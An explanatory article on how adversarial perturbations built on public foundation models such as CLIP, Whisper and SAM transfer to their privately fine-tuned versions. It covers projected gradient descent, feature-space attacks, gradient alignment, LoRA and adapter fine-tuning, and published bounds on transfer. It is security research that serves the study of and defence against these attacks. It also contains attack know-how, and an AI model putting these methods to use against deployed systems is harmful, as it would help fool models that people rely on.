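# Adversarial transfer between fine-tuned versions of one foundation model, and why it is hard to predict

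## What it means for an attack to transfer from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developer trains once on broad data so that other people can adapt it to their own tasks. Examples with public weights include CLIP, which matches images with text; Whisper, which transcribes speech; and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images. A hospital or a phone company that wants a specialised system can download such weights and fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of its own. The published model is the parent, the fine-tuned model is its child, and two children of the same parent are siblings.

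Fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses as well as skills from the pretrained model. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to make the model err. An attacker without access to a fine-tuned model's private weights can still download the pretrained model, build a perturbation on it and try that perturbation on the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model also errs, the perturbation has transferred. Many organisations treat the secrecy of their fine-tuned weights as a layer of protection, an assumption that Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) call fragile in *TransferBreaker*, a study of speech recognition. How fragile it is varies a great deal from one fine-tuned model to another.

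### Building a perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, a number that training reduces and that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that makes the loss as large as possible. In most work on images, $S$ contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than a perturbation budget, epsilon. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. For sound, Nafez and colleagues tie the budget to loudness. They require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels, which limits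 the change in each audio sample to about 1/22 of the recording's root-mean-square level.

For a deep network this maximum has no formula, so attackers climb towards it. Their guide is the input gradient, which holds one number per pixel: how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Projected gradient descent, the standard method (despite its name it climbs the loss), repeats one update:

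$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, the budget is 8 and the step size $\alpha$ is 2. Earlier steps have produced the perturbation (+7, −3, −4), and the input gradient at this point is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). The attacker uses only the signs of the gradient, adding 2 to the first pixel, subtracting 2 from the second and adding 2 to the third, which gives (+9, −5, −2). The first value exceeds the budget, so the projection $\Pi$ reduces it to +8, and the step ends at (+8, −5, −2). The attacker then computes a new gradient there and repeats the process, typically for ten or more steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of the full budget.

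The update discards the size of each gradient entry, so the attacker takes only the signs of the entries from the model at each step. Whether a perturbation works on another model depends largely on how well those signs also suit that model.

### Who attacks whom

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's full architecture and parameters (*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, 2025), and so can compute the target's input gradient. A transfer attack computes a perturbation from the gradient of a different model, the surrogate, and uses it against the target. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors and tested each one's perturbations on all 60. Of the 3,600 ordered pairs, 60 are white-box, because the surrogate and target are the same detector, and the other 3,540 are transfer.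 An attack from detector A on detector B counts separately from one from B on A, because the two may not succeed equally often.

Within a family of fine-tuned models, the direction matters even more, since it decides what an attacker needs to own.

Most papers study transfer from the pretrained parent to its fine-tuned children. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) attacked fine-tuned image classifiers with perturbations from their source model, and pointed out that someone could release a pretrained model for this purpose. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) built universal perturbations, each a single fixed pattern for all inputs, without knowing the children's tasks. In the threat model of *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), the attacker has the parent and a test image from the child's task, knows nothing about the fine-tuning, and can access the child only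 by sending it inputs. Nafez and colleagues also forbid the attacker from querying the child while building the perturbation.

In a sibling-to-sibling attack, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the parent and uses it as the surrogate. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested this with 352 image classifiers fine-tuned from 21 families of public models, in about 20,000 pairings of surrogate and target. *TransferBreaker* uses this attack as the harder test of a defence. The attacker knows the defender's training recipe, applies it to the public parent with different data, and uses the resulting model as the surrogate. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* found early on that perturbations transfer better between two networks fine-tuned from the same model than between networks trained independently.

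Experiments on transfer from child to parent are hard to find, probably because the parent is usually public, so an attacker can use its gradient directly and needs no surrogate. This kind of transfer would matter if a developer kept the parent private and released only a fine-tuned version.

### Attacking labels or attacking features

The maximisation above needs a label and a loss, which both depend on the task. In speech recognition, parent and child both transcribe speech, so Nafez and colleagues maximise the parent's transcription loss. This requirement is a serious obstacle with SAM, because a child may have a different task. SAM outlines an object that the user has marked, while one of its published children labels 13 types of organ in abdominal CT scans. An attacker who does not know the child's task has no organ labels from which to compute a loss. The attacker could still target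 SAM's own outlines, but a small decoder at the end of the network produces them. Developers who adapt SAM normally retrain that decoder from scratch, according to *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), so the attack would target a decoder that the child no longer has.

What does carry over is the encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into features, the list of numbers from which later layers compute an answer. (Many papers call it the backbone.) An attack on features drops the label altogether and pushes the features of the perturbed input away from those of the clean one. In the version that Arakelyan and colleagues call the backbone attack, projected gradient descent maximises

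$$1 - \cos\left(f(x), f(x+\delta)\right)$$

where $f$ is the encoder and the cosine measures how nearly two feature vectors point the same way. The attack begins at a random point inside the budget. It has to, since at the clean image the distance is zero, its minimum, and the gradient there vanishes.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, apply the same idea to CLIP, but to each patch of the image separately and in all 12 blocks of one of the encoders. They reason that an attacker who does not know the task cannot know which region of the image matters for it. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) combines a loss on the encoder's final features with one on its attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer weighs parts of an input against each other.

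An attack on a pretrained model's features needs no labels, but a large shift in features does not necessarily cause an error in a fine-tuned version. Suppose the fine-tuned model classifies images into 10 classes with a linear layer on top of 768 features. The features can then move in at least 758 independent directions without changing any output. An attacker working from the pretrained model does not know which directions those are, and can only hope that a large enough shift will also change the fine-tuned model's outputs.

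### What fine-tuning changes

How much of the pretrained model's encoder remains in a fine-tuned version depends on the fine-tuning method. Most cases in this literature use one of four methods.

| Method | What training changes | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight of the encoder, and any new output layers | nothing |
| Linear probing | one new linear output layer | the whole encoder |
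| LoRA | two thin matrices beside each adapted weight matrix | the parent's own weight matrices |
| Adapters | small new layers inside the network | all of the parent's layers |

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares full fine-tuning, which adapts the pretrained features to the task, with linear probing, which keeps them frozen. The difference is large for an attacker because linear probing leaves the child's encoder identical to the parent's. An attack on the parent's features is therefore a white-box attack on everything in the child except its last layer.

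LoRA and adapters are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The software paper *Adapters* (2023) gives the general definition, a frozen set of pretrained weights plus a trained set that is either new or a selection from the old. The method of *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $\theta_0$, so that a layer computes

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

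If $\theta_0$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and the thin matrices have an inner dimension (rank) of 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual recipe, in which $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so the fine-tuned encoder is identical to the pretrained one until training changes it. After training, the developer can add the product of the thin matrices to $\theta_0$, which changes the model's weights but not its shape.

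*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adapters for language models. In this original sense, adapters are small extra layers with a narrow middle that stay in the network permanently. On a standard set of language tasks, they came within 0.4% of the performance of full fine-tuning while adding 3.6% more parameters per task.

A fine-tuned model with few trained weights does not necessarily behave much like the pretrained model. The rank in LoRA limits the number of directions in which a layer's output can change, but not how far it can move along them. Fine-tuned models in practice also mix tuning methods. The fine-tuned SAM models that Xia and colleagues attacked had encoders tuned with LoRA or adapters, and all had fully retrained decoders.

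### The mapping gap

Xia and colleagues note that the parent and child minimise different losses on different data, which leads to an "input-output mapping gap and gradient disparity". Here, "mapping gap" means both that the parent and child compute different things from the same input and that their input gradients point in different directions.

Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the parent's and child's input gradients, describes the second half. In the invented three-pixel example, the parent's gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). If the child's gradient for the same clean image is (0.1, 0.3, 0.4), the alignment is about 0.11. A first step of size 2 that follows the signs of the child's own gradient would raise its loss by roughly 1.6. The step that follows the parent's signs, (+2, −2, +2), raises the child's loss by only 0.4 because it pushes the second pixel the wrong way.

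The mapping gap is best read as a description of a situation, because Xia and colleagues did not turn it into a measured quantity. They offer a cosine far below 1 as an example of the disparity, but set no threshold and give no separate number for the difference in mapping. Anyone who wants a number has to decide what to measure. The name has not become standard either. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), on video models, uses the term "gradient mismatch" for essentially the same problem.

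A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version often can't be compared by their outputs. If one produces an object outline and the other a map of 13 organs, subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Researchers can instead compare features or gradients. The two encoders usually have the same shape, so their features for one image line up entry by entry. A large distance between those features can still be harmless, for instance if fine-tuning has rotated all the features and the fine-tuned model's output layer has rotated with them. Gradients can be compared because both are taken with respect to the same pixels, but computing a gradient requires a loss, and the two models' losses differ. A researcher can apply one common loss, such as feature distance, to both encoders, or use each model's own loss. These choices may give different gradient alignments for the same pair of models, and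 either alignment will vary from image to image.

Another option is to run a white-box attack on each model and compare the resulting perturbations, as Xia and colleagues did for SAM and its medical fine-tuned version. This comparison can mislead when the attack starts from a random point, because two perturbations can then point in unrelated directions even with no mapping gap between the models. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent against one small network from many random points around the same image. The runs ended at nearly equal losses, but the angles between their end points were close to 90 degrees.

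### Why success rates do not compare across studies

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of inputs on which it causes an error. In this field, success rates are mostly not comparable across papers.

Studies of transfer use different perturbation budgets. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that they have moved from 16/255, where strong attacks now succeed fairly easily, to 8/255 and even 4/255. The budget an attack needs also depends on its goal. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mainly uses 4/255 for attacks that only need to cause some error, but reports that most attacks that must produce one particular wrong label succeed almost 0% of the time at that budget.

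Papers also differ in which inputs they count. Mamede and colleagues count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Arakelyan and colleagues divide by all test images, so mistakes the target would have made anyway count as successes. Suppose a fine-tuned model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those 80 while the other 20 stay wrong. The success rate is 50% under the first rule and 60% under the second. An attack that does nothing would score 0% under the first and 20% under the second. The benchmark in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) keeps only images that every target classifies correctly. This is fair among those targets, but the set of images would change with each new target, so the benchmark reports the targets' accuracy under attack instead of a success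 rate.

Tasks other than classification may have no success rate to report. Xia and colleagues score organ segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true regions, and use other error measures for shadows and camouflaged animals. Speech researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100%. For example, a three-word sentence transcribed as seven wrong words scores 233%. None of these measures can be converted into the share of inputs that fool the model.

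In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published rankings of systems and attacks compare results that aren't comparable or rely on measurements of low validity. Their example is prompts that get language models to break their safety rules, but the argument applies more generally. For transfer from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions, comparisons are safer within a single study that keeps the budget, inputs and metric fixed and varies only the fine-tuned model.

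An outsider usually has access to the parent's weights, which are public, and may know or be able to guess some facts about the child, such as its task, the kind of data it was trained on, and whether its developer trained the whole encoder or only the last layer. But the outsider usually can't access the child's weights, and so can't compute its input gradient. The question is whether the parent and these facts about the child are enough to predict how often the parent's perturbations will fool the child.

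## How a change in weights turns the direction of an attack

An attacker who has only the parent computes a direction on the parent and hopes that it also raises the child's loss. For small perturbations, the size of that rise is a matter of geometry, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out for any surrogate and target. They treat the target's loss as a surface with a constant slope over the short distance that the budget allows:

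$$\ell_t(x+\delta) \approx \ell_t(x) + \delta^\top g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the target's input gradient and $\delta$ is the perturbation the attacker built on the surrogate. The last term is their inner product, which is the sum over all pixels of the change in each pixel times the target's slope at that pixel. Changes in the wrong direction cancel some of the damage done by changes in the right direction.

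### How much of a white-box attack survives

Suppose the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, its l2 norm, to $\varepsilon$. The attacker does best on the surrogate by spending the whole length along the surrogate's gradient $g_s$, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$. Putting this into the estimate gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta \ell_t = \varepsilon\, \frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta$$

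where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along $g_t$ itself and gain $\varepsilon \|g_t\|_2$. The surviving fraction is therefore $\cos\theta$, the gradient alignment. At an alignment of 0.3, the transferred perturbation does 30% of the damage that a white-box perturbation of the same length would do. At zero it does nothing, to first order, and a negative alignment means that the attack makes the child's loss fall.

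Most attacks on images use a cap on each pixel instead, the l-infinity norm. The best perturbation on the surrogate then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and a white-box attacker would gain $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. The surviving fraction becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|} = 2A - 1$$

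where $A$ is the share of the target's total absolute slope that lies on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign. Demontis and colleagues give the cosine for the l2 case and remark only that the definition changes slightly for other budgets. In the three-pixel example from earlier, the parent and child agree in sign on the first and third pixels, which carry 0.5 of the child's total slope of 0.8. So $A$ is 62.5%, and a quarter of the white-box gain survives, although the cosine is only 0.11.

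With three pixels, the two measures can easily disagree. In a full-size image, they are close if the paired entries of the two gradients follow a joint normal distribution, because the expected surviving fraction under the per-pixel cap then also equals the cosine. Real gradients fit this distribution only roughly, but well enough to make the cosine a reasonable summary for both kinds of budget.

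The fraction leaves out the length of the target's gradient, which Demontis and colleagues list as a separate influence on transfer. If one child's gradient is five times as long as another's, a perturbation with an alignment of 0.2 raises the first child's loss as much as a white-box attack would raise the second's. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient lengths between models trained with different learning algorithms. Their third influence is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of data. This matters more when attackers fine-tune their own surrogate than when they attack from the parent, whose weights are already fixed.

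The estimate also ignores curvature. If the target's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the true rise in loss can differ from the estimate by up to $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. Doubling the budget doubles the estimated rise but quadruples this possible error. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates an upper bound on transfer, proved by Yang and colleagues in 2021, that includes a term for curvature. The bound is a fraction with the denominator

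$$\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2$$

The bound holds only while this denominator is positive, and a larger denominator means a tighter limit on transfer. $B$ is the maximum length of either model's gradient, $\bar{S}$ is an upper limit on the cosine between the gradients, and $\ell_{\min}$ is a constant that depends on the losses. Alignment has surprisingly little effect on the middle term. If $\bar{S}$ falls from 1 to 0, which makes the gradients perpendicular, the expression in brackets falls from 2 to about 1.71. This shrinks the middle term by only 15%, while halving $B$ shrinks it by 50%.

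### Where the deviation comes from

The geometry takes the two gradients as given. To see how fine-tuning pulls them apart, Xia and colleagues split the encoder into $m$ blocks, each of which passes its output to the next. They write each block of the child as the parent's block plus a correction:

$$y^i = f^i(y^{i-1}) + h^i(y^{i-1})$$

Here $y^{i-1}$ holds the activations that reach block $i$ in the child, $f^i$ is the parent's version of the block, and $h^i$ is the correction added by fine-tuning. The correction is defined as the difference between the child's block and the parent's, so the equation holds without any assumptions about it.

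By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product with one factor per block. Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly every output of the block responds to every input. Write $F_i$ for the Jacobian of the parent's block, $H_i$ for the Jacobian of the correction, and $v$ for the slope of the loss with respect to the encoder's final output. The child's gradient is then $v(F_m+H_m)\cdots(F_1+H_1)$, the parent's is $vF_m\cdots F_1$, and the difference is

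$$g_t - g_s = v\left[(F_m+H_m)\cdots(F_1+H_1) - F_m\cdots F_1\right]$$

This is Proposition 1 of Xia and colleagues in slightly different notation. With two blocks, the bracket expands to $F_2H_1 + H_2F_1 + H_2H_1$. The first term is the change in the first block as the old second block transmits it, the second is the change in the second block, and the third is the interaction between the two changes. With twelve blocks there are 4,095 such terms. They can reinforce each other or cancel, and the sizes of the $H_i$ do not determine which.

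In a small example, the parent has twelve linear blocks that each pass their input through unchanged, and fine-tuning makes each block rotate its input by 5 degrees, all in the same plane. If all twelve rotate the same way, the child's gradient ends up 60 degrees from the parent's. The cosine is 0.5, so a transferred attack keeps half of the white-box strength under an l2 budget. If the blocks alternate between clockwise and anticlockwise, the rotations cancel and the cosine is 1. The child then computes exactly what the parent computes, so every attack transfers at full strength.

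In both cases, fine-tuning has changed each block by about 8.7% of the size of its original weights, so the two children are equally far from the parent in weight space. Depth also matters, because if eighteen blocks rotated the same way, the angle would reach 90 degrees and the attack would have no first-order effect.

If a coin toss instead sets each block's direction of rotation, the average cosine is about 0.955. Twelve 5-degree turns in unrelated directions of a high-dimensional space give about the same figure. Small, unrelated changes therefore reduce transfer very little, and the damage comes from changes that push consistently in one direction. Fine-tuning trains all the blocks together towards one goal, so there is no strong reason to expect their changes to be unrelated.

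Xia and colleagues cannot know the child's $H_i$, so they replace it with the parent's own Jacobian multiplied by Gaussian noise and look for perturbations that still work under that noise. To simplify, they drop every term with more than one noise factor and use the noise to represent block $i$ and everything after it. The resulting loss rewards a shift in the encoder's final features plus randomly weighted shifts in the features of earlier blocks. On average, the noise only rescales the parent's Jacobian and doesn't turn it in any particular direction, so it resembles the coin-toss child more than the child whose blocks all rotate one way. The loss still made their attack far more damaging to the medical version of SAM, so the noise model is useful to an attacker even if it describes fine-tuning poorly.

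### What the formula leaves out

Proposition 1 has a gap because Xia and colleagues evaluate the Jacobians in both of its products at $y^{i-1}$, the activations inside the child. An attacker who runs the parent gets the parent's activations, which differ from the child's starting at the first changed block. This would make no difference if every block were linear, because the Jacobians would be constant, but real encoders contain many nonlinear steps, whose Jacobians depend on their inputs.

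The formula in Proposition 1 can give the wrong answer. Suppose the parent's first block passes on a single number unchanged, and the second is a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Fine-tuning subtracts 1 in the first block and leaves the second alone, so for an input of 0.5, the ReLU receives 0.5 in the parent and −0.5 in the child. Its slope is 1 in the parent and 0 in the child, so the parent's gradient gives no useful information about the child at this input. But Proposition 1 gives a deviation of exactly zero, because the correction is the constant −1, whose Jacobian is zero.

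The slope $v$ has the same problem. Both products start with the slope at the child's output, whereas the attacker uses the slope at the parent's output, often for a different loss. Let $v_t$ be the child's slope, and let $v_s$ and $F_i^{\circ}$ be the slope and Jacobians that the attacker actually computes on the parent. The full deviation is then

$$g_t - g_s = v_t\left[\prod_i (F_i+H_i) - \prod_i F_i\right] + \left[v_t\prod_i F_i - v_s\prod_i F_i^{\circ}\right]$$

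with each product running from the last block to the first. Proposition 1 is the first half. The second half contains the effect of fine-tuning on blocks whose own weights never changed, along with the effect of the new loss. It could be small for a lightly tuned child and large for a child with a new task, but nothing in the derivation shows which half dominates.

An attack can transfer well even when the deviation is large. Suppose fine-tuning doubled the encoder's final output without changing the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The child's gradient would be twice the parent's, so the deviation would be as long as the parent's gradient. Every sign would still agree, and the parent's perturbation would work as well as a white-box one. The deviation reflects differences in both length and direction, but only direction affects an attack that uses signs.

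### A frozen encoder with a new head

*From Pretrain to Pain*, the study of video models, restates the formula as part of its Theorem 1 and adds a case for children whose encoder stays frozen. Its proof for the fine-tuned encoder starts from the gradient of the parent's loss and, in the next expression, evaluates that gradient at the child's features, as Xia and colleagues do.

In the frozen case, the developer trains only a new head, the output layers that turn the encoder's features $z$ into an answer. The theorem writes the new head as the old head plus a correction $h^g$, and the deviation becomes

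$$g_t - g_s = \nabla \mathcal{L}(y_\tau)\, \nabla h^g(z)\, \nabla f(x)$$

where $y_\tau$ is the child's output and $f$ is the encoder. The features are now identical in the parent and child, so the mismatch in activations inside the encoder disappears. The slope of the loss still comes from the child in both gradients, as before. The subtraction also requires the old and new heads to produce outputs of the same shape, which SAM and its medical child do not.

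The factor $\nabla f(x)$ on the right is more useful than the deviation itself because it is the Jacobian of the public encoder, which an outsider can compute exactly. If the encoder produces 768 features, the child's input gradient must be a weighted sum of the 768 patterns in that matrix, one per feature. The attacker knows every pattern but not the weights in the sum, which depend on the private head. If fine-tuning changes the encoder, the patterns change too, and the attacker no longer knows them exactly. The video experiments are consistent with this. The three action detectors with frozen encoders lost more of their accuracy than the one with a fine-tuned encoder, although the detectors also differed in other ways.

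### Why a low cosine can be enough

Both Xia and colleagues and *From Pretrain to Pain* describe the problem as a cosine far below 1. Such a cosine doesn't necessarily make an attack fail, because even 0.1 is high in spaces with very many dimensions.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The cosine between two random directions in a space of that size averages zero, with a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1 is almost 39 times as large, and two unrelated gradients would practically never reach it, even though the angle between them would still be 84 degrees. Under the bell-curve assumption, a cosine of 0.1 means that the two gradients have the same sign on about 53% of the values, a slight majority whose effect adds up over the whole image.

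Freezing the encoder raises the alignment expected by chance. If the encoder's 768 patterns were equally strong and unrelated to one another, the gradients of two random heads would have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, which is 14 times the figure for random directions in the whole image. In practice some patterns are stronger than others, which raises the figure further. So part of the alignment between a parent and a child with a frozen encoder comes from sharing that encoder, whatever the new task is.

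A transferred attack with a tenth of the white-box strength can be enough if the white-box attack needs only a small part of the allowed budget. If a white-box attack fools a fine-tuned model at a budget of 0.5/255, then to first order a transferred attack with an alignment of 0.1 needs ten times as much, or 5/255. This is well within the commonly used budget of 8/255. For a more robust model that a white-box attack fools only at 2/255, the transferred attack would need 20/255 and would fail at the usual budget. Undefended networks are often more like the first model, which is one reason poorly aligned attacks can still succeed.

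The cosine at the clean image also describes only the first step of an attack. Projected gradient descent computes a new gradient at each step, and the alignment can rise or fall between steps. The calculation applies to an attack on features only after the random start has moved the image.

### Bounds that compare populations of models

A different approach avoids gradients and compares groups of models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* imagines one population of surrogates, from which the attacker can draw, and another of possible targets. Its loss measures how badly the attack fails, so lower is better for the attacker. $R_S$ is the average loss of a perturbed image $\hat{x}$ over the surrogates and $R_T$ the average over the targets. The argument starts from an identity:

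$$R_T(\hat{x}) = R_S(\hat{x}) + \left[R_T(\hat{x}) - R_S(\hat{x})\right]$$

The attacker can push the first term down. The difference in brackets is the transferability gap, and the paper limits it with a quantity called the adversarial model discrepancy. In its simplest version, collect all perturbed images within the budget whose average loss on the surrogates is at most $r$. For each, take the absolute difference between its average loss on the targets and on the surrogates. The largest of these differences is the discrepancy $D$, and for losses between 0 and 1,

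$$R_T(\hat{x}) \le R_S(\hat{x}) + D$$

Restricting the set to images that already fool the surrogates makes sense because disagreements over harmless images don't affect transfer. Suppose the loss is 1 when an attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, and a perturbation fails on 5% of the surrogates. If $D$ is 0.6, the perturbation fails on at most 65% of the targets, so it succeeds on at least 35%. If $D$ is 0.95 or more, the inequality doesn't guarantee any success. The inequality is nearly a tautology, since the gap for one perturbed image can't exceed the largest gap in a set that contains it. Other versions, which compare probability distributions differently, let the attacker reduce the weight of the discrepancy but add a term proportional to $r$.

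The full theorem also accounts for an attacker having only $K$ surrogates, not the whole population. It replaces $R_S$ with the worst average loss on those surrogates within a small neighbourhood of the perturbed image, and adds a penalty for the limited sample. The bound is therefore better at a flat minimum, where the loss stays low throughout the neighbourhood, than at a minimum where it is low only at one point.

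The sampling penalty is very large for images. With the neighbourhood's radius set equal to the budget parameter in the formula, the penalty for a 224 by 224 colour image stays above 1 until the attacker has more than 26,000 surrogates. For a loss that never exceeds 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. A wider neighbourhood reduces the penalty but raises the worst loss inside it. The theorem is better read as advice on how to choose surrogates than as a guarantee about any particular attack. The paper uses it to argue for surrogates with varied weaknesses, and acknowledges that the terms involving the targets are intractable because the target models are unavailable.

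For fine-tuning, the surrogate population could be a single model, the parent, and the target population could be all the children that developers might produce from it. The discrepancy is then close to 1 if even one perturbation that fools the parent fails on nearly all of those children. The attacker's own perturbation may transfer much better than that worst case.

### Why none of this gives a forecast

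Each of these results depends on information about the child that an outsider doesn't have. The first-order estimate requires the child's input gradient. Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 require the slope of the child's loss and the correction in every changed block or in the head. The discrepancy requires the average loss of the target population.

Later results also depend on the target model. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) bounds the target's loss by the surrogate's loss plus the largest difference between the two models' losses around the perturbed image, which can't be computed without the target. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) covers attacks on multimodal language models. It proves that, after a single gradient step, one way of matching local image features works better on the victim than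 a simpler one. The proof assumes that the victim's gradient changes only gradually and that gradients across models meet a separation condition, neither of which an attacker can check for a closed model.

A limit on how much each block changed may be too loose to predict whether an attack will transfer. If an outsider knew that fine-tuning had changed each block's Jacobian by at most a fraction $\eta$ of its size, then for $m$ linear blocks that preserve lengths, with the same slope $v$ at the output, the gradient would differ from the parent's by at most $(1+\eta)^m - 1$ times the length of the parent's gradient. With twelve blocks and the 8.7% from the rotation example, this limit is 1.73. A deviation longer than the parent's gradient can turn it by more than 90 degrees, so the limit cannot rule out an attack that backfires. Guaranteeing a positive cosine would require $\eta$ to stay below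 about 5.9%. The actual deviations in the example were 1 when all blocks rotated the same way and 0 when they alternated. The limit is even looser in real encoders, which stretch some directions far more than others.

An attacker who lacks a private child's weights can fine-tune several children of their own and measure the alignment between each one and the parent. The measurements give a typical value for that training recipe and kind of data, and some idea of the spread. How well they fit the private child depends on how closely the attacker's data and training match the developer's.

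## Measurements of how far fine-tuning moves a model

Researchers who have the weights of both a foundation model and its fine-tuned version can measure how far the weights moved, how similar the features remained, and how easily a white-box attack fools the fine-tuned model. Most studies that did this were designed to explain accuracy or forgetting, so applying their results to adversarial transfer takes some care.

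### Distance between weights

The simplest measure is the l2 distance between the fine-tuned model's weights and the pretrained model's. By this measure, fine-tuned models stay close to the pretrained model. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended up near one another, had similar features and made similar mistakes, while models trained from random weights ended up farther apart and made different mistakes.

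In *TLDChoiceNet* (2026), fine-tuning moved the weights less when the pretraining dataset resembled the fine-tuning dataset.

However, distance doesn't measure direction. In the rotation example, two children were the same distance from the parent, but an attack kept half its strength on one and all of it on the other. Raw distances are also hard to interpret. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports an average difference of 1.26 per layer after fine-tuning an ImageNet model on artworks, which could be large or small depending on the size of the original weights.

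### New directions from LoRA

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied the structure of the change as well as its size. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into channels ranked by strength. Each channel takes the part of the layer's input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a gain and outputs the result along one direction. The researchers compared the ten strongest channels of each fine-tuned matrix with the parent's channels. They called a channel an intruder dimension if its direction had low cosine similarity with every one of the parent's.

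LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning produced almost none and mostly made small adjustments to existing channels. LLaMA2-7B language models fine-tuned with LoRA on code or mathematics had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. The mathematics model had none at rank 2,048. However, a low setting of alpha, the number that scales LoRA's update, brought them back even at very high ranks.

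Intruder dimensions cause forgetting, meaning worse performance on the kind of data the parent was trained on. Across a range of learning rates for RoBERTa-base, a smaller language model, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.971 with the loss on pretraining data. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. Shuttleworth and colleagues also shrank the strongest intruder dimension in every matrix of one LLaMA2-7B model to 30% of its size, which removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%.

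An intruder dimension could plausibly change the direction of the child's input gradient, because the layer now responds strongly to a mixture of directions that did not stand out in the parent. But Shuttleworth and colleagues didn't measure input gradients, and their other results are a reason for caution. After training on a single task, LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy. It forgot more at large learning rates and when the researchers fine-tuned one model on six tasks in a row. So a LoRA child's weight matrices can have a structure quite unlike the parent's while its behaviour stays closer to the parent's than full fine-tuning would leave it.

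### Similarity of features

Most comparisons of features use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced as an index for neural networks. It starts with a set of $n$ inputs, say images. For every pair of images, the researcher takes the inner product of the parent's two feature vectors, after subtracting the average feature vector. The result is an $n$ by $n$ table of which images the parent treats as alike. The researcher then makes the same table for the child. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and runs from 0 to 1. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred features of parent and child, with one row per image, the linear version is

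$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

CKA depends only on the relations between images, so it stays at 1 if fine-tuning just rotates all the features or multiplies them by one constant. This makes it suitable for studying transfer, because an attack that maximises the cosine distance between clean and perturbed features would work equally well on a rotated encoder.

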